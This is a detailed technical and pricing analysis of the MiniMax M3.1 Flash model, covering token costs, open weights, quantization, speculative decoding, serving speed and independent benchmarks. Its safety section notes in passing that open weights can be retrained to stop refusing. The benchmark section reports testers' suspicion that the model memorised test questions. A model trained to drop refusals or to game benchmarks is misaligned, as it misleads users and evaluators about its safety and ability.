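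On M3, the three parts cost 6, 10.8 and 6 cents, a total of 22.8 cents, so the lower prices alone save 62%. MiniMax claims in its launch post that agentic tasks cost 70% less than on the model's predecessor. To save 70% here, M3.1 Flash would also have to use about a fifth fewer tokens than M3, for a total of 6.8 cents.

On other tasks, the new prices would be enough by themselves. The saving is always at least 50%, and it rises with the share *f* of the M3 bill that goes on cached input:

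$$\text{saving} = 50\% + 25\% \times f$$

In the example *f* is 47%, and it would have to be 80% for a saving of 70%. An agent could reach that by working in smaller steps. If it did the same job in 100 calls instead of 20, still with about 100,000 input tokens in each, the cached input would rise from 1.8 million to 9.8 million tokens, while the new text and the output would stay the same. The task would then cost 71 cents on M3 and 21 cents on M3.1 Flash, a saving of 71%.

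MiniMax's claim is therefore plausible for agents that make many short calls. The claimed saving would also be easier to reach with prompts above 512,000 tokens, where M3's rates double. MiniMax didn't specify which tasks it used. It probably compared the new model's price with M3's discounted price, because a company press release published by 财经网, *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强，速度提升3倍，价格降低70%* (2026), uses that price for its other comparisons. Compared with M3's list price, the 20-call task would be 81% cheaper.

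The saving is smaller for work without much repeated text. Puter calculated the cost of a customer support chatbot that handles 50,000 messages a month, with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per message and no caching. M3.1 Flash halves the monthly bill, from $33 on M3 to $16.50. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reports in *大肥鱼遇劲敌* that the average cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests fell by 57%, from $0.51 to $0.22.

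These calculations assume that both models write the same number of tokens. On simple jobs M3.1 Flash may write far more, because users can't turn off its reasoning, which runs at Max effort by default. Suppose the email-sorting program from the previous section uses 500 input tokens and a 5-token answer for each email. A thousand emails cost about 16 cents on M3 with reasoning off. The same emails cost 38 cents on M3.1 Flash if it writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each one. M3.1 Flash is cheaper only if it writes fewer than about 130 tokens of reasoning per email.

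### DeepSeek's peak and off-peak prices

DeepSeek introduced its current prices with V4.1 Flash on 10 September, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). 智东西 lists the same yuan prices for the 17 October version, V4.1 Flash-1017. All three rates double at peak times.

The next table gives the cost of the 20-call and 100-call tasks in yuan, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens.

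| Model and tariff | 20 calls, 90% cached | 100 calls, 98% cached |
|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| M3 | 1.60 | 4.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 0.87 | 1.19 |

Off-peak, DeepSeek never costs more for the same tokens, because new input and output cost the same on both models and cached input costs a fifth as much on DeepSeek. At peak times, M3.1 Flash costs half as much as DeepSeek for new input and output but 2.5 times as much for cached input. M3.1 Flash is then a third cheaper on the 20-call task, while DeepSeek is cheaper on the 100-call task. If the amounts of new input and output stay the same, the two models cost the same at about 6.7 million cached tokens, or 97% of the input.

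Such high cached shares occur in practice, and DeepSeek (2026) says that charges for cached input often make up a large share of the cost of running agents.

A customer's time zone also affects what DeepSeek costs. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, and LLM Gateway's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists the same hours for the newer model. In Beijing, these are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m., most of the working day. A developer in New York who works from 9 to 5 never pays the peak rate. Only 35 of the week's 168 hours are peak hours, so repeating the 20-call task around the clock would cost an average of 0.53 yuan per task on DeepSeek, slightly less than on M3.1 Flash.

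Models rarely use the same number of tokens on a task. 雷峰网 had M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek each build a 3D model of a school campus for the web from a hand-drawn plan and a table of building sizes. Both met the main requirements. M3.1 Flash cost about 6.50 yuan, with 98.1% of its input cached. DeepSeek cost about 6.52 yuan at peak prices and would have cost about 3.26 yuan off-peak.

M3.1 Flash finished in 55 minutes and DeepSeek in about 121. For a programmer waiting for the result, an hour is worth far more than 3 yuan. But the site ran M3.1 Flash in MiniMax's own coding application and DeepSeek in OpenCode, so part of the difference in time and token use may come from the software. The site also compared the models on only one task.

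### Other hosts and subscriptions

Other companies also sell access to M3.1 Flash. ModelIndex.ai's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five providers on 23 October, including MiniMax. Parasail, Together and Wafer charged the same as MiniMax. InferenceNet was cheaper, at $0.10 for input, $0.55 for output and $0.01 for cached input, although it had raised its output price from $0.50 that day. At those rates, the 20-call task costs 6.6 cents, about a quarter less than from MiniMax.

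Providers may run the model at different precisions, so a cheaper provider may not offer exactly the same quality. ModelIndex.ai lists a 4-bit version at InferenceNet and an 8-bit one at Parasail. Switching providers mid-task also means paying the full input rate for the history again, because one company's servers can't read another's cache. If the agent in the 20-call example switched after 150,000 tokens of history, resending them would cost 2.25 cents at MiniMax's normal rate instead of 0.2 cents from the cache.

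Businesses can buy prepaid credit for M3.1 Flash through AWS Marketplace, the software store of Amazon's cloud division. A $5,000 payment buys $5,100 of credit, while a $1,000 payment earns no extra credit.

MiniMax sells individuals a subscription called M Plan in three tiers: Go, Explore and Build. All three include M3.1 Flash and tools for making images and audio, and the two higher tiers also include video. Annual subscribers get 12 months for the price of 10. MiniMax limits usage over periods of five hours and one week, and unused allowance doesn't carry over. Longer conversations and higher effort levels use up the allowance faster. Subscribers who run out can buy credit at the same rates as customers without a subscription. MiniMax recommends paying by the token for production use, such as an app that serves other people.

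M Plan replaced the Token Plan, which cost $20, $50 or $120 a month. Existing subscribers can keep renewing the old plan at the same price. When M3 came out, van Weelie estimated the $20 plan's allowance at about 1.7 billion tokens, enough for about 830 of the 20-call tasks. At M3.1 Flash's normal rates, $20 pays for 230 of these tasks. Subscriptions can therefore be much cheaper for people who use most of their allowance, but paying by the token is cheaper for someone who runs only a few tasks a day.

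### Costs in MiniMax's benchmark charts

MiniMax's launch post includes charts that plot cost against score for AutomationBench, DeepSWE and Agents' Last Exam. 雷峰网 describes the model as the best value on the AutomationBench chart and second to DeepSeek on coding.

Running M3.1 Flash on Agents' Last Exam cost 739 yuan, or roughly $110, according to 智东西. If that covered all 152 tasks, the average attempt cost 4.9 yuan, more than eight times as much as the 20-call example. The model passed 45 tasks, so each success cost about 16 yuan, or roughly $2.50. That is very little for professional work, but a customer would also have to pay someone to check the results, because 107 of them were wrong.

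MiniMax doesn't state in the text of its launch post whether the charts use DeepSeek's peak or off-peak prices. DeepSeek's cost differs by a factor of two between them, which is enough to change which model looks like better value.

The price difference between M3.1 Flash and the most expensive models is far larger than the effect of any of these details. 雷峰网 quotes a developer called Hassan, who had M3.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each make a web page for a hardware product. The M3.1 Flash page cost $0.014 and the Opus page cost $1.22, about 87 times as much, and Hassan was pleased with the cheaper one. At M3.1 Flash's output price, $0.014 buys at most about 23,000 tokens, so this was a short job compared with most agentic tasks.

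### The price cut and MiniMax's shares

Caixin presented the launch of MiniMax's first new text model in more than four months as a large price cut aimed at customers who want good value. It noted that Yan Junjie, the company's founder and chief executive, had already stressed value for money when MiniMax reported its second-quarter results.

MiniMax's shares opened higher on 20 October but then fell by as much as 6.21%, according to 金融界's *MiniMax发布新一代Flash模型！股价高开低走，一度大跌6.21%，距历史最高点回调超87%* (2026). Caixin reported a low of HK$168.3, the lowest since the company went public. Analysts at Citi, however, wrote that the model strengthened MiniMax's competitive position and could help it earn more from developers and businesses.

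Two days later, the shares fell below their issue price of HK$165. 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026) reported that Hong Kong's main technology index was down more than 4% at the time. now財經's *【AI泡沫快爆？】MiniMax「人踩人」急瀉逾7% 插穿招股價* attributed the fall to bad news about AI companies and the weak market, not to the model. According to 信報's *異動股丨MiniMax挫一成 月之暗面發布K3模型首個重大升級*, the shares rose 16% on 23 October, the day MiniMax released the weights, and were down about 11% on the morning of 26 October, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because so many other things were affecting the share price, the fall after the launch is weak evidence that investors disliked the cut.

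## The open weights of 23 October 2026: design changes, memory and speed

The weights MiniMax released on 23 October show why M3.1 Flash is cheaper to serve than M3, which is the same size. 凤凰网科技 lists three changes from M3: MiniMax made the last full-attention layers sparse, moved most of the model and its cache to 4-bit numbers, and found a new way to distribute power among its chips. vLLM adds a small draft model, DSpark, to generate answers faster.

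### Sparse attention in all 60 layers

M3's first three layers still used full attention. M3.1 Flash uses MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) there too.

Three of M3's 60 layers used full attention, and on long prompts they needed more operations than the 57 sparse (MSA) layers combined. By the formula in Lai and colleagues' paper, a full-attention layer needs 28.4 times as many operations as an MSA layer for a prompt of 1,048,576 tokens, so the three were equivalent to about 85 MSA layers.

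| Prompt length (tokens) | Operations in a full layer, relative to an MSA layer | Share of M3's attention operations in its three full layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 times | 11% |
| 100,000 | 13.8 times | 42% |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4 times | 60% |

Making the three layers sparse removes 58% of the attention operations in prefill at the longest length. For a 10,000-token prompt, the saving is about 6%, which few users would notice.

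Sparse attention in every layer would also help decoding. With 1 million tokens of context and 8-bit numbers, M3 reads 10.5 gigabytes from its cache for each token it generates, and this change would lower that to 7.8 gigabytes.

The change may have a drawback, because no layer of M3.1 Flash lets a token draw on every earlier token. The first three layers of M3 did, so a token could still use an earlier one that the indexer did not select in any other layer. The loss may be small, because in the first few layers the model has hardly begun to combine information from different parts of the text. In its launch post, MiniMax attributes part of the speed gain to greater sparsity, but it does not compare the model with and without the three full-attention layers.

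### Four-bit experts and a four-bit cache

凤凰网科技 describes the second change as W4A4 for the routed experts and Q8KV4 for attention. The experts now use 4 bits for weights and 4 bits for activations, the intermediate numbers that pass through the network. Attention previously used Q8KV8, so queries still have 8 bits, but stored keys and values now have 4 instead of 8. The same applies to the indexer.

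Using 4 bits for both weights and activations saves time as well as memory, because recent NVIDIA chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly and faster than 8-bit ones. But in attention the queries and keys have different formats, so vLLM fetches the 4-bit keys and values from memory and converts them to 8 bits inside the chip just before multiplying. A new instruction for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips speeds up that conversion. vLLM reports that the instruction makes the indexer's scoring up to 1.7 times as fast in decode, and attention over the selected blocks up to 1.3 times as fast.

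MiniMax kept the shared expert at higher precision. Every token passes through it, so a rounding error there affects the whole text. Based on M3's layer sizes, the shared experts also hold only about 3.2 billion parameters in total, so converting them from 8 to 4 bits would save just about 1.5 gigabytes.

The 4-bit format is NVFP4. MATLOWAI's *MiniMax H3 FL2VA pruned, NVFP4 (Blackwell)*, a model page for one of MiniMax's video models, describes the format's layout. Each group of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale factor, and each table of numbers also has a single 32-bit scale, which is too small to matter for memory.

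Small groups limit the precision lost to unusually large values. The largest number NVFP4 can store before scaling is 6, so if the largest value in a group is 0.6, a scale of 0.1 fits. If one value were 6.0 instead, the scale would have to be 1, and every value below 0.25 in that group would round to zero. With groups of 16, an outlier affects at most 15 other values.

The scale factors are also the reason that the cache shrinks by less than half. Sixteen 8-bit values take 16 bytes. In NVFP4, they take 8 bytes plus 1 for the scale, or 9 in total:

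$$4 + \frac{8}{16} = 4.5 \text{ bits per value}, \qquad 1 - \frac{4.5}{8} = 43.75\%$$

The 4-bit format lowers the cache from 61,440 to 34,560 bytes per token, not counting the index keys, which fall from 128 to 72 bytes per token in each layer. The index keys matter more for speed than for memory, because they make up nearly everything that an MSA layer reads at long context lengths. At 1 million tokens, the 4-bit format lowers the data read per output token from 7.8 gigabytes to 4.4. The format and the sparse first layers together make this 58% less than M3 reads.

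The same arithmetic roughly explains the size of the download, which is 250.1 gigabytes according to vLLM, 44.6% smaller than the 8-bit version of M3. If the experts have the same dimensions as M3's, they hold 413 billion parameters. M3's 8-bit format, MXFP8, stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 values, so it uses 8.25 bits per parameter.

| Part of the model | M3, 8-bit version (GB) | M3.1 Flash (GB) |
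|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (calculated) | 426 | 232 |
| Everything else (the remainder) | 26 | 18 |
| Total published | 451.5 | 250.1 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the experts. The rest of the model also shrank a little, probably because MiniMax stored more of it in 8 bits instead of 16. Unsloth says the published files use NVFP4 for the expert layers and MXFP8 for the rest.

### How training prepared the model for rounding

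Developers can round a model to lower precision after training it. *MiniMax M3 NVFP4*, an unofficial 4-bit version of M3 made this way, keeps attention, the indexer, the router and the image encoder at higher precision and leaves the KV cache unchanged. Its makers also had to calibrate the format by running sample texts through the model to find how large its activations get. They chose long texts with a lot of reasoning because those produce the extreme values.

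MiniMax used quantization-aware training instead, in which the model already works with rounded numbers while it learns. According to Unsloth, this covered both attention and the routed experts. MiniMax's announcements don't go into the procedure, but the usual method keeps two versions of every parameter. One is precise, and training updates it. The other is the rounded copy, which the model uses for its predictions:

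$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

Here *w* is the precise parameter, *s* is the scale of its group, and "round" picks the nearest value that the format allows.

With a scale of 0.1, a parameter of 0.52 rounds to 0.6 rather than 0.4. Suppose a lower value would improve the model's predictions, and each training step subtracts 0.01 from the precise copy. After one step the copy is 0.51 and still rounds to 0.6. After three steps it is 0.49 and rounds to 0.4. If training kept only the rounded copy, these small changes would be lost.

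Rounding causes the same problem MiniMax had with the indexer, because a tiny change in a parameter usually has no effect on the predictions. Developers get around this by ignoring the rounding when they calculate the effect of a change. A correction computed for the rounded value, 0.6, is applied directly to the unrounded value, 0.52. Training also adjusts the model's other parameters to compensate for the remaining error.

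Training rounds the cached keys and values in the same way. Errors in keys can have a large effect because attention takes exponentials of the scores. An error of 0.5 in one score multiplies that token's weight by 1.65 before normalization. Errors in index keys can change which blocks the model selects, though most swaps will be between blocks with nearly equal scores. A model trained with these errors can learn keys that stay distinct after rounding.

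### How many conversations fit on four chips

A server's memory has to hold the weights and the cache of every conversation in progress. vLLM compared M3 and M3.1 Flash on four NVIDIA B300 chips, with conversations of 256K (262,144) tokens. The chips had room for 28 conversations at once with M3 using an 8-bit cache, and 76 with M3.1 Flash.

| | M3 | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (GB) | 451.5 | 250.1 |
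| Cache per conversation (GB) | 16.1 | 9.1 |
| Conversations that fit | 28 | 76 |
| Cache for all of them (GB) | 451 | 689 |
| Weights and cache together (GB) | 902 | 939 |

Four B300s have about 1,150 gigabytes of memory. The remaining 200 gigabytes or so have to hold the index keys, working space and extra copies of the attention layers, which this setup puts on every chip while dividing the experts among the four.

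The smaller cache alone would raise the number of conversations that fit in memory from 28 to about 50. The other 26 fit because the weights take up 201 gigabytes less. On a larger group of chips, the weights use a smaller share of the memory, so the advantage over M3 would be closer to the 1.8 times that the cache alone provides.

The smaller experts also matter more when many people use the model at once. If the model produces a token for each of 76 conversations in the same pass, and the choices of experts are independent, it uses about 91% of the experts, so the chips have to read almost all 232 gigabytes.

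### Power-aware scheduling

凤凰网科技 briefly describes the third change as dividing power among the computing cards in a fine-grained way that keeps their performance high. Chips slow down when they reach their power limit, and a data centre can supply only a limited amount of electricity to a rack. Prefill tends to use more power than decode, in which chips often wait for memory.

Suppose eight chips share 8,000 watts. If each has a fixed limit of 1,000 watts, four that are busy with prefill may have to slow down while four on decode use only 700 watts each. Raising the limit to 1,200 watts for each prefill chip and lowering it to 750 for each decode chip would let the prefill chips run faster, and the limits would total 7,800 watts.

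MiniMax's actual method may differ, and it is separate from the downloaded files. Anyone who runs the weights on other machines benefits from the sparse layers and 4-bit numbers but has to manage power separately.

### DSpark and speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, instead of making a full pass for each token. Checking eight tokens often takes little longer than producing one, because the chip reads the same cache and many of the same weights either way.

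vLLM's recommended setup for NVIDIA chips has DSpark propose 7 tokens at a time. One round might go as follows, if the text so far is "The program runs on Linux but" and every word is a single token:

1. DSpark proposes "fails on Windows because the path uses".
2. M3.1 Flash processes all seven words together and calculates, for each position, how likely it finds every possible next token.
3. It accepts the first five words and rejects "path".
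4. It replaces "path" with a token of its own, such as "file", and discards "uses", which DSpark had chosen to follow "path".
5. The next round starts from "fails on Windows because the file".

This round adds six tokens in one pass of the large model. If M3.1 Flash had accepted all seven guesses, it would have added an eighth token of its own, because the same pass gives the probabilities for the position after the last guess.

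The method doesn't have to lower the quality of the answer. vLLM writes that it preserves the target model's output behaviour, and the standard rule for accepting tokens shows why. If the small model gives a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the large model accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

Suppose only two words are possible. The small model gives "red" a probability of 60% and "blue" 40%, while the large model gives them 45% and 55%. The small model proposes "red" 60% of the time, and the large model accepts three quarters (45/60) of those proposals, so "red" appears 45% of the time. The rejected 15% become "blue", which raises "blue" from 40% to 55%, and both words then appear with the large model's probabilities.

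Bad guesses cost time, however. If each proposed token has the same chance *a* of being accepted and DSpark proposes *k* tokens, the average number of tokens added per round is

$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

With an acceptance rate of 80%, 7 proposals give 4.2 tokens per round and 3 proposals give 3.0. At 60%, the figures are 2.5 and 2.2, so the last four proposals add only about 0.3 tokens per round. Code with many repeated names is usually easier to predict than unusual prose. In vLLM's August tests on AMD chips, which included M3, the gain varied with the drafting method, the number of proposals and the kind of work. vLLM's recommended setup for M3.1 Flash on AMD chips uses 3 proposals instead of 7.

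A mixture of experts also gains less from guessing tokens ahead than a dense model of the same active size. Checking seven guesses and the token before them means processing eight positions. These would need about 29 different experts in each layer if the experts for each position were selected independently, compared with 4 for a single token. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, so the real number should be lower. On a busy server, the chips already read most of the experts, but they have less spare computing capacity for checking guesses that may be thrown away.

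M3 also had draft models, made by other companies. The start-up Inferact released one that used an older method called EAGLE3, and vLLM (2026) suggested starting with 3 proposals. NVIDIA followed on 22 July with a DSpark model for M3. The full title of the DSpark paper calls the method "semi-autoregressive", which means that it drafts partly in parallel and partly one token after another. The title also calls it "confidence-scheduled", which suggests that the number of tokens sent for checking depends on how confident the draft model is. This would avoid some wasted guesses.

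DSpark's own running time is a small part of the total. When vLLM made the draft model's attention 1.3 to 2 times as fast with new software, the time for a complete pass fell by 5%.

### Speed for one user and throughput per chip

Published speeds for M3.1 Flash range from 170 to 191,500 tokens per second because some measure how fast one user's answer appears, while others count the total tokens a chip handles across all users.

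An operator has to trade each user's speed against the server's total output. If a server takes 10 milliseconds to read the weights in each pass, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each user, a single user gets 99 tokens per second. With 100 users, a pass takes 20 milliseconds. Each user then gets only 50 tokens per second, but the server produces 5,000 in total, which makes each token much cheaper.

| Source | Hardware | Result | What it measures |
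|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Not specified | Median above 170; can exceed 200 | Output tokens per second in everyday use |
| vLLM | NVIDIA GB300 | Up to 418.9 | Tokens per second for one user |
| vLLM | NVIDIA Rubin | Up to 724.9 | Tokens per second for one user |
| vLLM | NVIDIA Rubin | Up to 191,500 | Total tokens per second for each chip |
| vLLM | AMD MI355X | Up to 133.3 million | Total tokens per dollar of hardware ownership cost |

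MiniMax's figures come closest to what its customers can expect. MiniMax also says the model runs nearly three times as fast as before, which would put the earlier median at around 60. The company doesn't give the prompt length or the number of users.

vLLM's results are the best ones at opposite ends of the trade-off, so no Rubin system reaches both of its figures at the same time. They come from AgentX, a test of serving speed that SemiAnalysis designed around coding agents. In *AgentX* (2026), Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and colleagues describe conversations with many turns and contexts of up to 1 million tokens, in which more than 95% of the input is already in the cache.

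The total of 191,500 tokens per second counts input as well as output. If it includes cached input, which a chip only has to load, the chip could be processing fewer than 10,000 tokens per second from scratch, because such a high share of the text is cached. It would write fewer still.

The AMD result works out to $0.0075 per million tokens. MiniMax charges about $0.022 per million input tokens when 95% of them are cached, and more for output. At those prices, an operator that matched vLLM's best throughput could more than cover its hardware costs. But real services have idle hours, and many can't serve users as slowly as the cheapest setting requires.

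MiniMax says that users processed more than 100 trillion tokens in the first 72 hours after launch, or about 386 million per second, as 杨 (2026) reports in *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B*. If MiniMax and vLLM count tokens in the same way, handling that load would take around 2,000 Rubin chips at vLLM's best rate.

Part of the difference between GB300 and Rubin comes from the hardware. According to vLLM (2026), a Rubin chip has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the older GB200 and 5 times its speed in NVFP4 arithmetic. In an earlier test with AgentX, Rubin handled 7.8 times as many tokens per chip as GB200 at the same speed per user. M3.1 Flash's best speed for a single user was only 73% higher on Rubin than on GB300, perhaps because faster arithmetic doesn't shorten communication between chips and some other steps.

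Software also made a large difference to speed. Operators commonly divide a model among four chips, and with M3.1 Flash each chip can take one of the four groups of query heads. But all four groups use the same index keys, so each chip would otherwise have to scan the index keys of the whole context. vLLM has each chip scan a quarter of the context, then combines the results. With 512K tokens of context on four GB300s, this made the indexer up to 3.3 times as fast in each layer, close to the maximum of 4.

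vLLM's new routine for the experts takes 20% less time in prefill, but the number of prompt tokens processed per second rose by only 7% because the routine is just one step of the process. Combining several small steps at the start of attention reduced the median wait for the first token by about 19% on four chips.

SemiAnalysis also runs its own comparisons and makes the runs public so that others can repeat them. Its *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* plots speed per user against throughput for different chips and serving programs. Besides AgentX, the site has a fixed test labelled 8K/1K, for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. That test suits ordinary chat but shows little of MSA's advantages, because at 8,000 tokens the cache is tiny compared with the weights, and even full attention would read it quickly.

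### Chips, hosts and the licence

MiniMax announced support from eight Chinese chip makers on release day. 凤凰网科技 lists Huawei's Ascend, T-Head, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, Biren, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar, along with NVIDIA and AMD. T-Head belongs to Alibaba, and Kunlunxin began as part of Baidu. The cloud companies supporting the model included Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten, Nebius, Modal and DigitalOcean. Tenstorrent also offers the model on its own AI chips, according to Design & Reuse's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Now Live on Tenstorrent*.

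Performance can differ between supported chips. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's format, and chips that can't calculate in it have to convert the numbers first. For example, vLLM's recommended command for AMD chips sets the experts to the 8-bit MXFP8 format, which may lose part of the memory saving. The reports by 凤凰网科技 and 杨 contain no speeds for the Chinese chips. Early users needed special versions of the software. vLLM supplied ready-made packages and expected to add the model to its normal development version about a week later.

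The weights come under the MiniMax Community License, as Unsloth notes on its download page. If the terms match those MiniMax published with M3, a design studio with annual revenue of $2 million could use the model commercially after emailing MiniMax a single notice, as long as it displayed the required credit. A bank with revenue above the $20 million threshold would need written permission first.

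These terms are looser than those for M2.7. MiniMax prohibited any commercial use of M2.7 without prior written authorization, however small the company.

### Running a compressed version at home

The published files total 250 gigabytes, far too much for a single gaming graphics card, which typically has 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth makes compressed versions that can run using both graphics memory and ordinary memory. Its guide gives the following sizes and memory requirements, assuming one conversation of up to 16,000 tokens. "Agreement" is how often the compressed version and the original assign the highest probability to the same next token.

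| Version | Download (GB) | Memory needed (GB) | Agreement, general chat | Agreement, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 129.4 | 134 | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| 2-bit | 143.9 | 150–160 | 88.5% | 95.7% |
| 3-bit (largest) | 194.0 | 208 | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| 4-bit | 249.4 | 256 | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| 8-bit ("lossless") | 259.1 | 272 | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The bit counts in the names are approximate. The model would take up 53 gigabytes at exactly 1 bit per parameter, but Unsloth keeps the more sensitive parts at higher precision, so its "1-bit" version averages 2.4 bits. The 4-bit version is only 10 gigabytes smaller than the lossless one, because most of the original is already in 4 bits. Anyone with 272 gigabytes of memory may as well use the lossless version.

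Even that version agrees with the original on only 97.8% of tokens in general chat. It stores the same numbers as the original, so the differences probably come from the calculations, such as how the software rounds activations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. The 4-bit version's 97.3% is therefore close to the practical maximum on this test.

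The 2-bit version's top choice would differ from the original model's for about 23 tokens in a 200-token chat answer. Many of those changes would be harmless, such as "big" for "large", but a single wrong name can break a program. On coding, Unsloth measured 91.2% agreement with the original for the 2-bit version and 97.6% for the 4-bit version. These tests compare next tokens, so they don't measure how many agentic tasks each version would complete.

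Speed depends on which memory holds the weights. With the 2-bit version, a computer has to read about 8 gigabytes of active weights for each token. Ordinary desktop memory that delivers 100 gigabytes per second would limit it to about 13 tokens per second, and a computer with fast memory shared between the processor and graphics chip could be several times faster. Processing images takes another 1.7 gigabytes of memory for the image encoder, and longer contexts and DSpark also take more.

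### Safety testing

MiniMax published no safety test results in its launch post, and the accounts of the release by 凤凰网科技 and 杨 mention none. The post presents security as a strength of the product, highlighting the model's 82% on CyberGym and good results in tests by MiniMax's own security experts. These tests measure what the model can do, not how often it refuses to help somebody attack a system without permission.

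Refusals matter less once the weights are public. A company that serves a model can watch for suspicious requests, close an account or change the model after a problem appears. MiniMax can't do any of this with downloaded copies, and it can't recall them. Users can also retrain the model. On release day, vLLM supported further reinforcement learning on the 4-bit weights with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Businesses use such methods to adapt a model to their work, but someone could also use them to train it to stop refusing.

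The same skills help people who defend software, and a model that scores well at reproducing known flaws may still be unable to break into a well-protected system. A useful safety report would have included tests of how much the model helps an unskilled attacker and whether it still refuses harmful requests after a small amount of retraining.

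## Independent tests from October to December 2026

Most of the benchmark scores so far come from MiniMax itself. The most detailed outside tests are by Artificial Analysis, a testing company that had ranked M2 first among open-weight models a year earlier. On launch day it gave M3.1 Flash 42 points on its Intelligence Index, 13 more than M3, but its test of factual knowledge found a "hallucination rate" of 93%. Some Chinese testers suspected that the model had memorised test questions.

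### The Intelligence Index

The index is a weighted average of several tests. Version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates to 7 September, was current when M3.1 Flash came out. Agent and general tests each made up 30% of that version, and coding and science tests 20% each, according to the announcement archived by the newsletter The Code.

Reports from launch week differ by a point. TMTPost's *MiniMax的低价攻势，撞上“背题”疑云* (2026), a Chinese article on the outside tests, gives M3.1 Flash 42 points on 19 October. Schock (2026), in *Preiskeller 🚪 Wer zahlt noch für KI?*, gives the same figure, while 雷峰网 gives 43 for 20 October. None of them explains the change. If the unrounded score was close to 42.5, a correction of a tenth of a point would have been enough to move the rounded score from 42 to 43.

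On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of the index with harder tests. It also raised the share of tests with private questions or answers from 45% to 60%, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the contents of version 5:

| Test | Work tested | Tasks | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects with many files | 91 | 15% | Yes |
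| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across web applications | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 66 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research on the command line | 70 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
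| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

A 10-point gain on FrontierCode therefore adds 1.5 points to the index, while the same gain on AutomationBench-AA adds only half a point.

By late November, Artificial Analysis listed M3.1 Flash at 29 and M3 at 19 on its new index. M3 had also scored 29 on the old index, before harder tests lowered both models' scores by about a third. M3.1 Flash's relative lead over M3 grew slightly, from 45% to 53%. Three tests new to the index, FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and the CritPt subset, make up 40% of it, so M3.1 Flash's lead is good evidence that its improvement over M3 extends beyond the tests MiniMax chose to publish.

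The score of 29 is above the median of 23 that Artificial Analysis gives for open-weight models of similar size. Claude Opus 5.5, which led the index when version 5 came out, scored twice as high, at 58.

AutomationBench-AA is the closest outside check on MiniMax's best result, its 62.2% on Zapier's public tasks. Artificial Analysis made this version with Zapier from tasks that developers can't see, so a model can't learn the answers by training on the 600 public ones. MiniMax claims first place on it, but the press release published by 财经网 gives no score. If the ranking is right, the model's strength in office workflows doesn't depend on having seen the public tasks.

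### Cost and time per task

Artificial Analysis also records what each model costs to test. Its figures are weighted averages per task.

| Index version | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3, October | $0.51 | $0.22 | 57% |
| 5, November | $1.29 | $0.49 | 62% |

Both reductions are smaller than the 70% MiniMax claims, but the model is still much cheaper to use. They fall within the 50% to 75% expected from the new prices alone. The cost per task more than doubled for both models in version 5, probably because its tasks are longer.

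Input accounts for most of this cost. Over the whole index, M3 used 10.4 billion input tokens and 105 million output tokens, a ratio of about 99 to 1. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "blended" price, $0.10 per million tokens for M3.1 Flash and $0.22 for M3, which assumes that one token in ten is output. For long agentic tasks, it gives too much weight to output and too little to the cache discount.

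Independent speed measurements don't support MiniMax's claim of a nearly threefold increase. Artificial Analysis had measured M3 at 125 tokens per second on MiniMax's own service, and MiniMax reports a median of 170 for M3.1 Flash, which is only 36% higher. MiniMax may have compared medians from everyday use, when its servers are busier than in a test.

M3.1 Flash also took almost as long per task as M3, 17.1 minutes compared with 17.6. Artificial Analysis calculates this time by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed, so the faster M3.1 Flash must have written more tokens per task, about a third more if it was 36% faster or almost three times as many if it was three times as fast.

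The average wait before the answer begins fell from 92 seconds to 50. A person asking a single question would notice the change, but a developer's agent working through a long task would finish at about the same time as before, at least on tasks like these.

### What the 93% hallucination rate measures

AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions that the model has to answer without tools. The model is instructed to answer only when it is confident and is told that declining is better than answering wrongly. Right answers add to the score, wrong answers subtract from it, and partly right answers and refusals count as zero.

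The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model gets right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

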